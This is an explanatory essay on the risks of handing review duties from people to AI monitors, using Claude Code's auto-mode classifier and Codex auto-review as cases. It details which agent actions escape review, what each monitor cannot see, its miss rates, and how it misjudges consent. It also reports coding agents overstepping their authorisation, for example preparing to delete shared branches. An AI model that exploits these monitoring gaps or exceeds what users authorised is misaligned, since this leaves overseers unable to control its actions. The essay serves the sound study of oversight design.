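# Vulnerability windows during handover from human oversight to AI monitors

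## Human review, AI monitors and the steps between them

A handover is the transfer of a review duty from people to an AI monitor, an AI system that examines actions, cases or records and approves, blocks or flags them. Hospitals, software companies, public agencies and online platforms have begun such handovers. People often start reviewing less before anyone knows how well the AI monitor does the job in practice. This can create a vulnerability window, a period of the handover when more harm gets through than before the handover began, or more than those in charge believe.

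A small and very recent example involves coding agents, AI systems that write software and also act on a computer by editing files, running commands and contacting other machines. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks those whose names fit a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's internal incident log.

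In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code asks the developer to approve most such commands before running them. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the command instead. It sees the developer's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that a persuasive agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. Here the classifier should block the deletion, since the request was vague and the damage would be permanent. The agent is then given the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

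Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the company's individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Later versions of the software extended the default to every plan. OpenAI had released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it changes the reviewer without giving the agent new powers.

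### What a reviewer does, and how to measure it

A reviewer has to see a case, judge it, stop it if it is harmful, and escalate it when the decision belongs to someone else. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight similarly, as monitoring a system and intervening when needed. It adds that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise trouble and the control to act on it. An AI monitor can also have one without the other. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a helper agent, a classifier reviews the helper's finished work, but if it finds something wrong it can only attach a warning to the report, which still goes through.

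Seeing what the agent does is the easiest of these tasks to overlook. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it may act freely, and its AI reviewer checks only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went unreviewed. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer therefore saw about 7% of the actions, and a person had to decide on 0.03%.

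To illustrate the measures in a small table, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a week and a reviewer checks 2,000 of them.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocks | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| Reviewer approves | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Reviewer never sees | 5 | 7,995 | 8,000 |
| Total | 25 | 9,975 | 10,000 |

- Coverage is the share of activity that the reviewer sees at all: 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%.
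- The base rate is the share of reviewed cases that are truly harmful: 20 of 2,000, or 1%.
- The catch rate is the share of truly harmful cases before the reviewer that the reviewer stops: 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly flags or blocks: 99 of 1,980, or 5%.

Medical papers call the catch rate sensitivity, and machine-learning papers call it recall.

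Low base rates make some of these figures misleading. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, just 16 of the 115 blocks in the table are correct, about one in seven. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right in 99% of the reviewed cases, while the reviewer in the table, who stops most of the harm, is right in only 95%. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for measuring how much harm a reviewer catches.

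Coverage matters just as much. The reviewer in the table has a catch rate of 80% but stops only 16 of the 25 harmful actions, because five never came up for review. An AI monitor that checked every action would stop 18, even with a lower catch rate of 72%. At the same false-alarm rate as the reviewer, it would also block about 500 harmless actions instead of 99. A handover can easily change coverage, catch rate and false alarms in different directions at once, so comparing only one of them can mislead.

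Catching more dangerous actions usually means more false alarms, and the first published figures for Claude Code's classifier show how large this tradeoff can be. The classifier's quick first pass, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's set of real cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second pass then re-examines the flagged actions. It can release them but cannot flag new ones, so it cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%.

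The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic had so few because an agent first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then somebody has to notice and record it. Given sampling error alone, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 ordinary actions. Most handovers share this imbalance because harmless cases are plentiful, so an organisation quickly learns how often its AI monitor raises false alarms but only slowly learns how much it misses.

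### The usual order of a handover

A cautious organisation moves from people to AI in roughly this order:

1. Human review only: people decide every case, and no AI monitor runs.
2. Shadow mode: people decide every case as before, while the AI monitor judges live cases and its verdicts stay hidden and change nothing.
3. Parallel running: people and the AI monitor both review the same live cases, and both verdicts can count.
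4. Partial handover: the AI monitor decides some cases alone, and people decide or check the rest.
5. AI review with human sampling: the AI monitor decides the cases, while people check a sample afterwards and take whatever it escalates.

In a staged rollout, the organisation increases the AI monitor's share of oversight in steps, each conditional on results from the last. A rollback returns oversight to people. Claude Code performs a very small, automatic rollback when it goes back to prompting the user after repeated blocks.

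The last step changes the kind of protection that people provide. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results in bulk over days or weeks and then retrains or redesigns the system. Sampling after the fact is systemic oversight. It can prevent similar errors in future, but it happens too late to correct the sampled case before it does harm.

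Medical papers describe the early part of this sequence most explicitly. In medicine, shadow mode is called a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes it as testing a model on current patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its predictions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes this the second stage of clinical introduction, because live cases reflect the real mix of patients, equipment and working habits, which old training data may lack. In a British evaluation of AI for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists also could not see the system's outputs, which the evaluators reviewed retrospectively.

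In practice, organisations often skip or merge steps. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 qualifying studies published from 2015 to 2025. Their terminology, aims and reporting varied widely, and there were no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, called the lack of guidance concerning because AI models that haven't been thoroughly tested can behave unpredictably in real settings.

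Coding agents shorten the sequence much further. When Claude Code asks a developer to approve a shell command, the prompt can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. Choosing that option replaces human review of most commands with AI review, with no shadow mode or parallel running on the developer's own projects. Developers who start with the current default may never have reviewed commands. They rely on tests that Anthropic ran beforehand on other people's work and in artificial environments, which may not resemble their own.

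Even then the handover is only partial. In auto mode, users can still set rules that require a prompt for chosen actions, and file reads and ordinary edits inside the project mostly proceed without review. The classifier reviews most of the remaining actions. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, so users of the same product can be at different steps of the handover at the same time.

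### Approving each action and watching for trouble

"Human oversight" covers two different jobs. An approver accepts or rejects an action before it happens, while a watcher lets the work run and steps in when something looks wrong. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the top two levels, the user is either an approver, who signs off on consequential actions, or an observer, who can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise steer the agent. Many real users fall between these two roles because they can interrupt an agent and redirect it.

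An agent that needs approval waits while the approver is away, whereas one that is only being watched carries on and can complete an irreversible action before the watcher returns. An approver can still fail by saying yes without reading, which the essay calls rubber stamping. But a watcher's coverage depends entirely on attention, and nobody records when the watcher wasn't paying attention.

Users of coding agents seem to shift from approving each step to watching the agent work as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval around 20% of the time, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.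 Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, since people who approve each step have little need to interrupt. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

People can also approve less often by reviewing a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which the agent sets out its plan and the user edits and approves it before work begins. The user can still intervene later, but the approval covers only the overall strategy, so the individual steps get some other check or none.

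### Why organisations hand over review

AI agents produce work faster than people can read it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows thorough human oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call this problem an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Automating AI research can widen the gap. Automated researchers generate more code and make more decisions per hour, which increases the need for oversight, while companies may keep fewer human researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. But automation can also narrow the gap, because a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff.

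Manual approval also slows the work, because each prompt halts the agent until someone answers. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) notes that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often with AI review than with manual approval.

In medicine, the pressure comes from a staff shortage. *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports that the United Kingdom is short of more than 2,300 full-time-equivalent consultant radiologists, a 32% shortfall that could reach 40% by 2030. The Royal College of Radiologists says demand for complex imaging is growing twice as fast as the workforce. The National Health Service spent a record £362 million in 2025 on stopgaps such as outsourcing, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage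 fixes in 5 years*. Nearly a million scan results in England still took longer than a month. Without an AI reader, those patients may have to wait a long time for a human to read their scans.

Reviewer fatigue is a different sort of reason, because the human review still formally takes place but has become less effective. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts, and Anthropic says that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users remove the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

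Anthropic and OpenAI sell these agents and benefit when the agents interrupt people less, so their account of fatigue deserves some caution. Fatigue alone also doesn't justify an AI monitor, since fewer and better-chosen prompts might help too. OpenAI advises customers whose reviewer sees too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox first. Still, if fatigue weakens human review, an AI monitor should be compared with the review people actually do. Anthropic judged its monitor's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for someone who had switched all the checks off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who read every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

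## What makes a handover period a vulnerability window

Comparing human reviewers with the AI monitor that will replace them leaves out the months of transition between the two. Regulators of hazardous industries treat such transitions as a separate risk. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers chemical plants, oil and gas installations and similar sites. It distinguishes the risks of an organisation's planned new structure from the risks of the change process. It cites the chemical company Hickson & Welch, where fires killed five employees in 1992 during the cleaning of a vessel of potentially unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganised, so inexperienced team leaders organised the job and reported to an overworked area manager. The same structure might have been safe a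 year later, once the team leaders had some experience.

### Adding up what gets through

The harm let through over a period is

harmful events × (1 − catch rate) × cost per event,

summed over the parts of the period if any of these changes along the way. The catch rate here has to cover all harmful events, including those that never come up for review. For the coding agent's week in the earlier example, that makes it 64% rather than 80%.

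Suppose 100 equally harmful events happen each month, and a reviewer sees each one. People catch 60% of them. The organisation then runs a partial handover for three months, splitting cases equally between people and an AI monitor. During the handover, people's catch rate falls to 40%, and the newly deployed monitor catches 55% of the harmful events it reviews. After that, the monitor reviews every case and catches 90%.

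| | People catch | AI monitor catches | Let through per month | Managers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | – | 40 | 40 |
| Partial handover (three months) | 40% | 55% | 52.5 | 25 |
| Afterwards | – | 90% | 10 | 10 |

During the partial handover, people miss 30 events a month and the AI monitor misses 22.5. That is 12.5 a month more than before, or 37.5 more over the three months. Most of the increase comes from the people's half, where 10 more events a month are missed than before, compared with 2.5 more in the AI monitor's half. If people catch 40% of their share, the AI monitor would have to catch 80% of its share to bring the total missed back to 40 a month.

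From the fourth month, 30 fewer events get through each month than under the old arrangement, which offsets the 37.5 extra misses in 1.25 months. Over the first year, 247.5 events get through, against 480 if people had carried on monitoring. Even if a longer preparation could prevent all 37.5 extra misses, each month of delay would let through 30 events that the finished AI monitor would have stopped, so the delay would reduce total misses only if it lasted less than 1.25 months.

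This result depends heavily on the AI monitor reaching 90%. If it only reaches 65%, it saves five events a month and the recovery takes seven and a half months. If it stays at 55%, there is no recovery. The calculation also assumes that sparing some people later makes up for the harm to others during the handover, which the people harmed may reasonably dispute.

Industrial guidance applies a stricter rule. HPOG's *Managing Major Accident Hazard Risks* (2020), written for companies planning organisational or technical change, makes maintaining safety during the transition, as well as after it, the first objective. Planners should set targets for improvement only after that. This rule would reject the handover in the example, even though it roughly halves the year's harm. That seems too strict if the 90% is well established, but the extra misses come first and the savings are a forecast. The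 forecast often comes from people who want the change for reasons other than reducing risk, which HPOG notes is common when organisations make such changes.

### Performance, belief and fallback gaps

A vulnerability window can involve three different gaps, and they call for different remedies.

- A performance gap means that the catch rate has fallen below its old level.
- A belief gap means that the catch rate is lower than managers think.
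- A fallback gap means that nobody could take over if the AI monitor failed.

In the example, the performance gap is the fall in the overall catch rate from 60% to 47.5%. Strictly, the comparison should be with what the old reviewers would have caught on the same events. If harmful events rise from 100 to 150 a month and people still catch 60% of them, the number missed rises from 40 to 60, but the handover didn't cause the increase.

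The belief gap is larger. Managers assume that people still catch 60% and that the AI monitor already catches 90%, perhaps because it did so in tests. They therefore expect 25 events to get through, but 52.5 do. Overestimating the AI monitor accounts for 17.5 of the 27.5 additional events.

In practice it could be worse, because managers see only those of the 100 harmful events that reviewers catch, and that number falls from 60 a month to 47.5. If they work backwards using the catch rates they believe in, they will conclude that only about 64 harmful events occurred and about 16 got through. The drop in detection then looks like a drop in harm, which gives them good reason to speed up the handover. HSE advises organisations to start measuring before a change so that they have a baseline for comparison. Here, a baseline helps only if it includes an estimate of the events missed as well as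 a count of those caught.

The pace of a handover can depend on people's confidence in the system. In an interview in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), for example, a practitioner speaking about the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at the start and then, as confidence in the system grew, to "incrementally release the human". This order is sensible, but confidence can grow simply because nobody has noticed a miss.

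Keeping a human reviewer can also give false comfort. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while review turns into confirmation. Gaube and colleagues describe a related illusion, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Both arguments are conceptual and include no estimate of how common the problem is.

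*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors already do most of the review of AI research and development at the leading companies, and that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It recommends measuring end-to-end detection, meaning how reliably problems are caught after allowing for gaps in coverage and mistakes by the AI monitor and human reviewers. Separate figures for each stage can mislead. If an AI monitor sees 90% of harmful actions and flags 80% of those, and people act correctly on 90% of the flags, the whole system stops only about 65% of harmful actions. Coverage claims also need careful reading. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that Anthropic's assessment of its coverage applies to its "most-used internal platform", and that OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings.

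A fallback gap lets no additional harmful events through until the AI monitor fails. If the AI monitor in the example fails for a month after the organisation has disbanded its human reviewers, all 100 harmful events get through, two and a half times as many as in any month before the handover. If the reviewers had stayed on, even at their reduced 40% catch rate, 60 would have got through. Averages make this risk look small, because the AI monitor would have to be out of action a third of the time before the average month became worse than under human review.

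HSE's advice on outsourcing fits this problem well. A company that contracts out safety-critical work should remain an "intelligent customer", with enough technical competence of its own to judge the contractor's work. It should also have a plan in case the contractor becomes unable or unwilling to deliver. HSE also warns that staff often hold important unwritten knowledge, which is lost when they leave unless the organisation makes an effort to capture it.

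The gaps need not occur together. If people had held steady at 60% and the AI monitor had started at 70%, only 35 events a month would have got through instead of 40, but managers expecting 25 would still have had a belief gap. This safer period would still be a vulnerability window, because managers who overestimate the protection may cut staff or let an AI agent do riskier work.

### The argument for expecting a window

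The case for expecting a vulnerability window in an ordinary handover has three premises:

1. People check less once an AI monitor is present.
2. The AI monitor's miss rate on live cases is unknown at first.
3. Harmful events do not pause while the organisation finds out.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Weaker human checking produces a performance gap only if the AI monitor does not compensate for it. An unknown miss rate produces a belief gap only if managers act as though they knew the rate. A manager who plans for anything between 50% and 90% is uncertain but not mistaken. The argument therefore also depends on the organisation being somewhat overconfident, which is common but not inevitable.

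**People check less.** Research on automation gives this premise some support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a study in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present, and another in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. The second study suggests that changes in the first months, whether towards more checking or less, may not last.

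*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI agent is reliable enough to deploy, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This bears only indirectly on the premise, though people often quote such findings against human oversight. If the AI is the better of the two, the combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat people working without it. More usefully, *READY or Not* concludes that an organisation should measure how often its human reviewers succeed or state the rate openly as an assumption.

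Reviewers can also miss problems because they have too much to do. HSE tells employers to plan for more work during a transition, even when the aim is to reduce the workforce, because staff need training and new procedures have to be written. Reviewers in a handover to AI may similarly have to label cases, investigate false alarms and learn a new tool while doing their old job. This would lower their catch rate even if they trusted the AI monitor no more than before, and in that case extra staff would help more than reminders to stay alert.

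**The miss rate is unknown.** An organisation usually has test results before the handover, but live cases can differ from test cases. It can learn the true rate sooner if a rough estimate is enough. Ten known harmful cases, if they are representative, are nearly enough to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 55%, because an AI monitor that catches 55% would stop nine or more of the ten only about 2% of the time. Telling 90% from 80% takes around 70 cases by a conventional statistical standard.

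The hard part is finding those 70 harmful cases. If 1% of cases are harmful, the organisation has to carefully recheck about 7,000 cases chosen at random. At that rate, the example's 100 harmful events a month would come from 10,000 cases. The AI monitor gets 5,000 of these, so the organisation would have to recheck nearly a month and a half of the monitor's work. If the people rechecking miss 40% of harmful cases, they need an even larger sample, and the cases they find will tend to be the ones that people recognise easily. This premise is therefore strong wherever harm is rare. Shadow mode can weaken it, since an organisation may collect many of the cases before it hands over any decisions.

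**Harmful events continue during a handover.** Patients still develop cancer while a hospital changes its software. A company can sometimes reduce the number of harmful events, for instance by giving a coding agent fewer permissions until it knows more about the AI monitor. But a handover can also increase them, because faster review lets an agent do more work. It would be a further problem if the overseen systems reacted to gaps in review. Harmful events also occur under human review, however, and when the reviewers are already falling behind, continuing to rely on them may be more dangerous than the handover.

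### An AI monitor that is better from the first day

One objection is that the argument assumes a poor AI monitor, since no performance gap could open if the monitor were better than people from the start.

That is true if the AI monitor takes over everything at once. With a catch rate of 70% from the first day, it lets through 30 events a month instead of 40. But if a more cautious organisation gives it only half the cases, and people's catch rate on the other half falls to 40%, 45 events get through. The increase comes from the half that people still check. The partial handover is worse than the old arrangement whenever their catch rate is below 50%.

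An immediate switch is not always the right choice for an organisation. It leaves people with no current role in review, so the fallback gap can open very quickly. It may also remove the people who could have checked whether the AI monitor catches 70%.

An AI monitor with a better average catch rate can also do worse on the most harmful events. Suppose that 10 of the 100 monthly events each do ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. People catch 60% of both kinds, so they miss harm equivalent to 76 ordinary events. An AI monitor that catches 75% of the ordinary events and 25% of the severe ones catches 70% overall, but misses harm equivalent to 97.5 ordinary events. The objection therefore succeeds only when the AI monitor is also better on severe events and the remaining human reviewers don't get worse by enough to cancel the benefit.

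### Permanent weaknesses and emergency takeovers

A vulnerability window has an end. If the AI monitor in the example took over completely and stayed at 55%, it would let through 45 events a month indefinitely. That would be a permanent weakness, and the calculations about recovering the losses would no longer apply. The two can look identical at the time, since in both cases a new AI monitor is doing worse than people used to. The difference is whether anything will end the period. HSE advises organisations to decide the end point of a change early and to set clear criteria for completing each step. Without these, a temporary arrangement can easily become the normal one.

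A driver's emergency takeover also differs from the handovers discussed here, since control passes from the machine to a person. When a partly automated car meets a situation it can't handle, it may signal the driver to take control within seconds, and the main concern is whether that one driver reacts in time. A handover of review usually takes months and involves a great many cases, so the main concern is the share of harm that gets through. The fallback gap matters in both, because both depend on whether a person can still do the job.

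### Earlier uses of the phrase

"Window of vulnerability" became a political phrase in the United States during the Cold War. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the window was supposed to open in the early 1980s, when new Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. It would close in the mid to late 1980s, when the United States planned to have new missiles of its own. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) remarked that analysts had too quickly turned this Western vulnerability into a Soviet "window of opportunity".

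The worry about a handover is that the old protection will decline before the new one is ready. President Reagan raised a similar concern on 2 October 1981, when he announced that a window of vulnerability was opening. He defended building the B-1 bomber, arguing that the gap between the ageing B-52 and its successor was too long. A reporter asked when exactly the window was, having heard both that it already existed and that it would not come until 1984 or 1987. Reagan replied that in some areas it was already there (Reagan Library, 1981).

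The missile window did not exist. Podvig compared American estimates with Soviet archives and found that American intelligence had expected the improved Soviet missiles to land within about 220 to 280 metres of their targets, but the figure in flight tests was around 400 metres. The Soviet force did not reach the capability American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier until 1991, and then only barely. Von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, traces part of the error to an outside panel that made worst-case estimates of Soviet accuracy. He adds that the Pentagon adopted an "interim" policy, still in force, of being ready to launch its silo-based missiles while under attack. Managers of a handover could make a similar mistake by assuming that their AI monitor is worse than it is. In the example, every month of needless delay would let through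 30 more harmful events.

Computer security specialists later used similar language for software flaws. Schneier (2000) wrote of a "window of exposure", and Schneier (2001) described it as a graph of danger over time, with the aim of minimizing the area under the curve. The danger rises as more people learn of a flaw, jumps when somebody writes a tool to exploit it, and falls after the developer issues a patch, though never to zero. Harm over the months of a handover can be added up in the same way.

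Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, tested this picture against reports of real break-ins. One case was a flaw in phf, a web server program for looking up names and telephone numbers. A researcher disclosed the flaw in February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. Break-ins did not increase significantly until August, and they continued until November 1998. The data cover only incidents that organisations chose to report, but they clearly show that the danger continued after a fix was available. Many administrators had not installed it. Arbaugh and colleagues also accept that cautious organisations are right to test a patch before installing it, although this leaves the old flaw open for longer. Similarly, a longer trial of an AI monitor prolongs exposure to the weaknesses of human review.

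The software case is simpler than a handover because it concerns a specific flaw, the harm comes from attackers, and the window closes on a given computer when somebody installs a working patch. In a handover, installing the AI monitor may open the window, and the monitor can miss unintended harm for reasons nobody has identified.

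## How well human reviewers did before the handover

In the example of a partial handover, people caught 60% of harmful events before the handover. If they had caught 90%, an AI monitor that caught 80% would have let more harm through than they did, even with a smooth transition. If they had caught 15%, almost any working AI monitor would have been an improvement from the first day. An organisation that never measured its human reviewers can't tell which case it is in.

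In August 2026, Anthropic published an unusually direct test of how well people review coding agents' actions. People stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The difference is large enough to withstand considerable criticism of the test. But the test concerned average reviewers and obvious dangers, and careful reviewers of subtler actions may do much better.

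### How auto mode decides

The classifier is only one of several checks in auto mode. As Anthropic described the system in March 2026, each action that the agent proposes goes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

1. Claude Code lets through a fixed list of actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also lets through whatever the user's own rules allow, except where a rule is so broad that the classifier would never see the riskiest commands.
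2. It lets through edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review those later in the project's version history.
3. The classifier checks everything else, first with a quick one-word verdict and then, if that verdict is to block, by reasoning through the case.
4. If it still blocks, the agent has to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

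Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, and also the output of earlier commands, because that output might contain hostile text from outside. Without the output, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Of the combinations Anthropic tried, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw the agent's commands but not the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

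The classifier decides whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user agreed to it. More than twenty default rules describe dangerous actions, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. Consent is harder to judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

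Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July and the default on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The safety data published in August come only from Claude Code, so they don't provide a human baseline for users of the other apps.

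Auto-review, the similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, gives its reviewer more to read, including the output of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, and lets it look up missing facts. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test set and approved about 99% of the requests that users had approved. The approval rate indicates how rarely the reviewer blocks requests that users would approve, but finding out whether those approvals were right would require testing the users.

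### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the prompt.

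The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught six. By subtraction, both caught the same 137 commands, and neither caught the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
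| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing the testers with the classifier would have lost six catches and gained 800. The classifier caught 96% of even the commands that the testers rejected. Sampling error matters little here because, with this many testers, the range for the human catch rate is only about 12% to 16%.

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier's 89.0% alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it missed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

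About one in ten commands, 110 in all, got past both reviewers. Anthropic can count these only because they were planted for the study. Estimating how many both reviewers missed is much harder on live cases.

The study reported no false-alarm rate for either reviewer, so the two can be compared only on how many commands they caught. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported earlier suggests that the classifier didn't do this, but that figure came from a previous version and from the company's own employees.

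People also did worse as sessions went on. Early in a session they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may have reached 50 prompts more often. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation, and it fits research on people who supervise automation. It would matter a lot in practice, because a developer who answers 100 prompts in a session answers half of them after the 50th.

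### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Such figures alone are weak evidence that nobody reads the prompts, though people often cite them as proof. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about that share, and people don't take this as a sign that it fails to check them.

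Users reject 3% of prompts overall, while the testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and let the rest through. These are different groups of people, but taken at face value, the figures suggest that obvious danger made a rejection only four or five times as likely.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people read requests that are rare and concern decisions they care about. The figure doesn't measure safety checking, though, because some of those users presumably just wanted a different design.

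Permission prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even an attentive user may have no way to know what a short, routine-looking command will do. Because the study covered only failures, it can't measure how often prompts prevented harm.

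Many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. This lowers the human baseline further, because the 13.6% catch rate applies only to prompts that somebody sees. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and people catch 13.6% of them in the three-quarters of sessions that start with prompts on, the overall catch rate is about 10%, not counting the effect of the rules.

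Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The survey didn't test whether they catch bad requests, and the testers in Anthropic's study might have described themselves similarly.

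### Why people may do better than 13.6%

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they lost nothing by approving a bad command and knew too little about the project to notice when a command was out of place. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them. It is hard to say which effect was stronger. To match the classifier, developers on their own projects would have to catch more than six times the share of bad commands that the testers caught.

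Human reviewers did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The rate rises to 68% if a phone call to the airport, which most people were happy to allow, is excluded.

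Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. People evidently can review an agent's actions fairly well under those conditions. A developer supervising a coding agent has a harder job, with dozens of technical commands to review, nearly all of them harmless.

The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts would restore people's attention. In a second group, an AI model handled eight actions by itself and sent the participant the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach, and an AI monitor that refers suspicious actions to people can stop only the ones they refuse. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and saw an average of about 11 prompts. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared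 with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. That comparison is not quite fair, because the third group saw prompts only for the kinds of action where they had chosen "ask".

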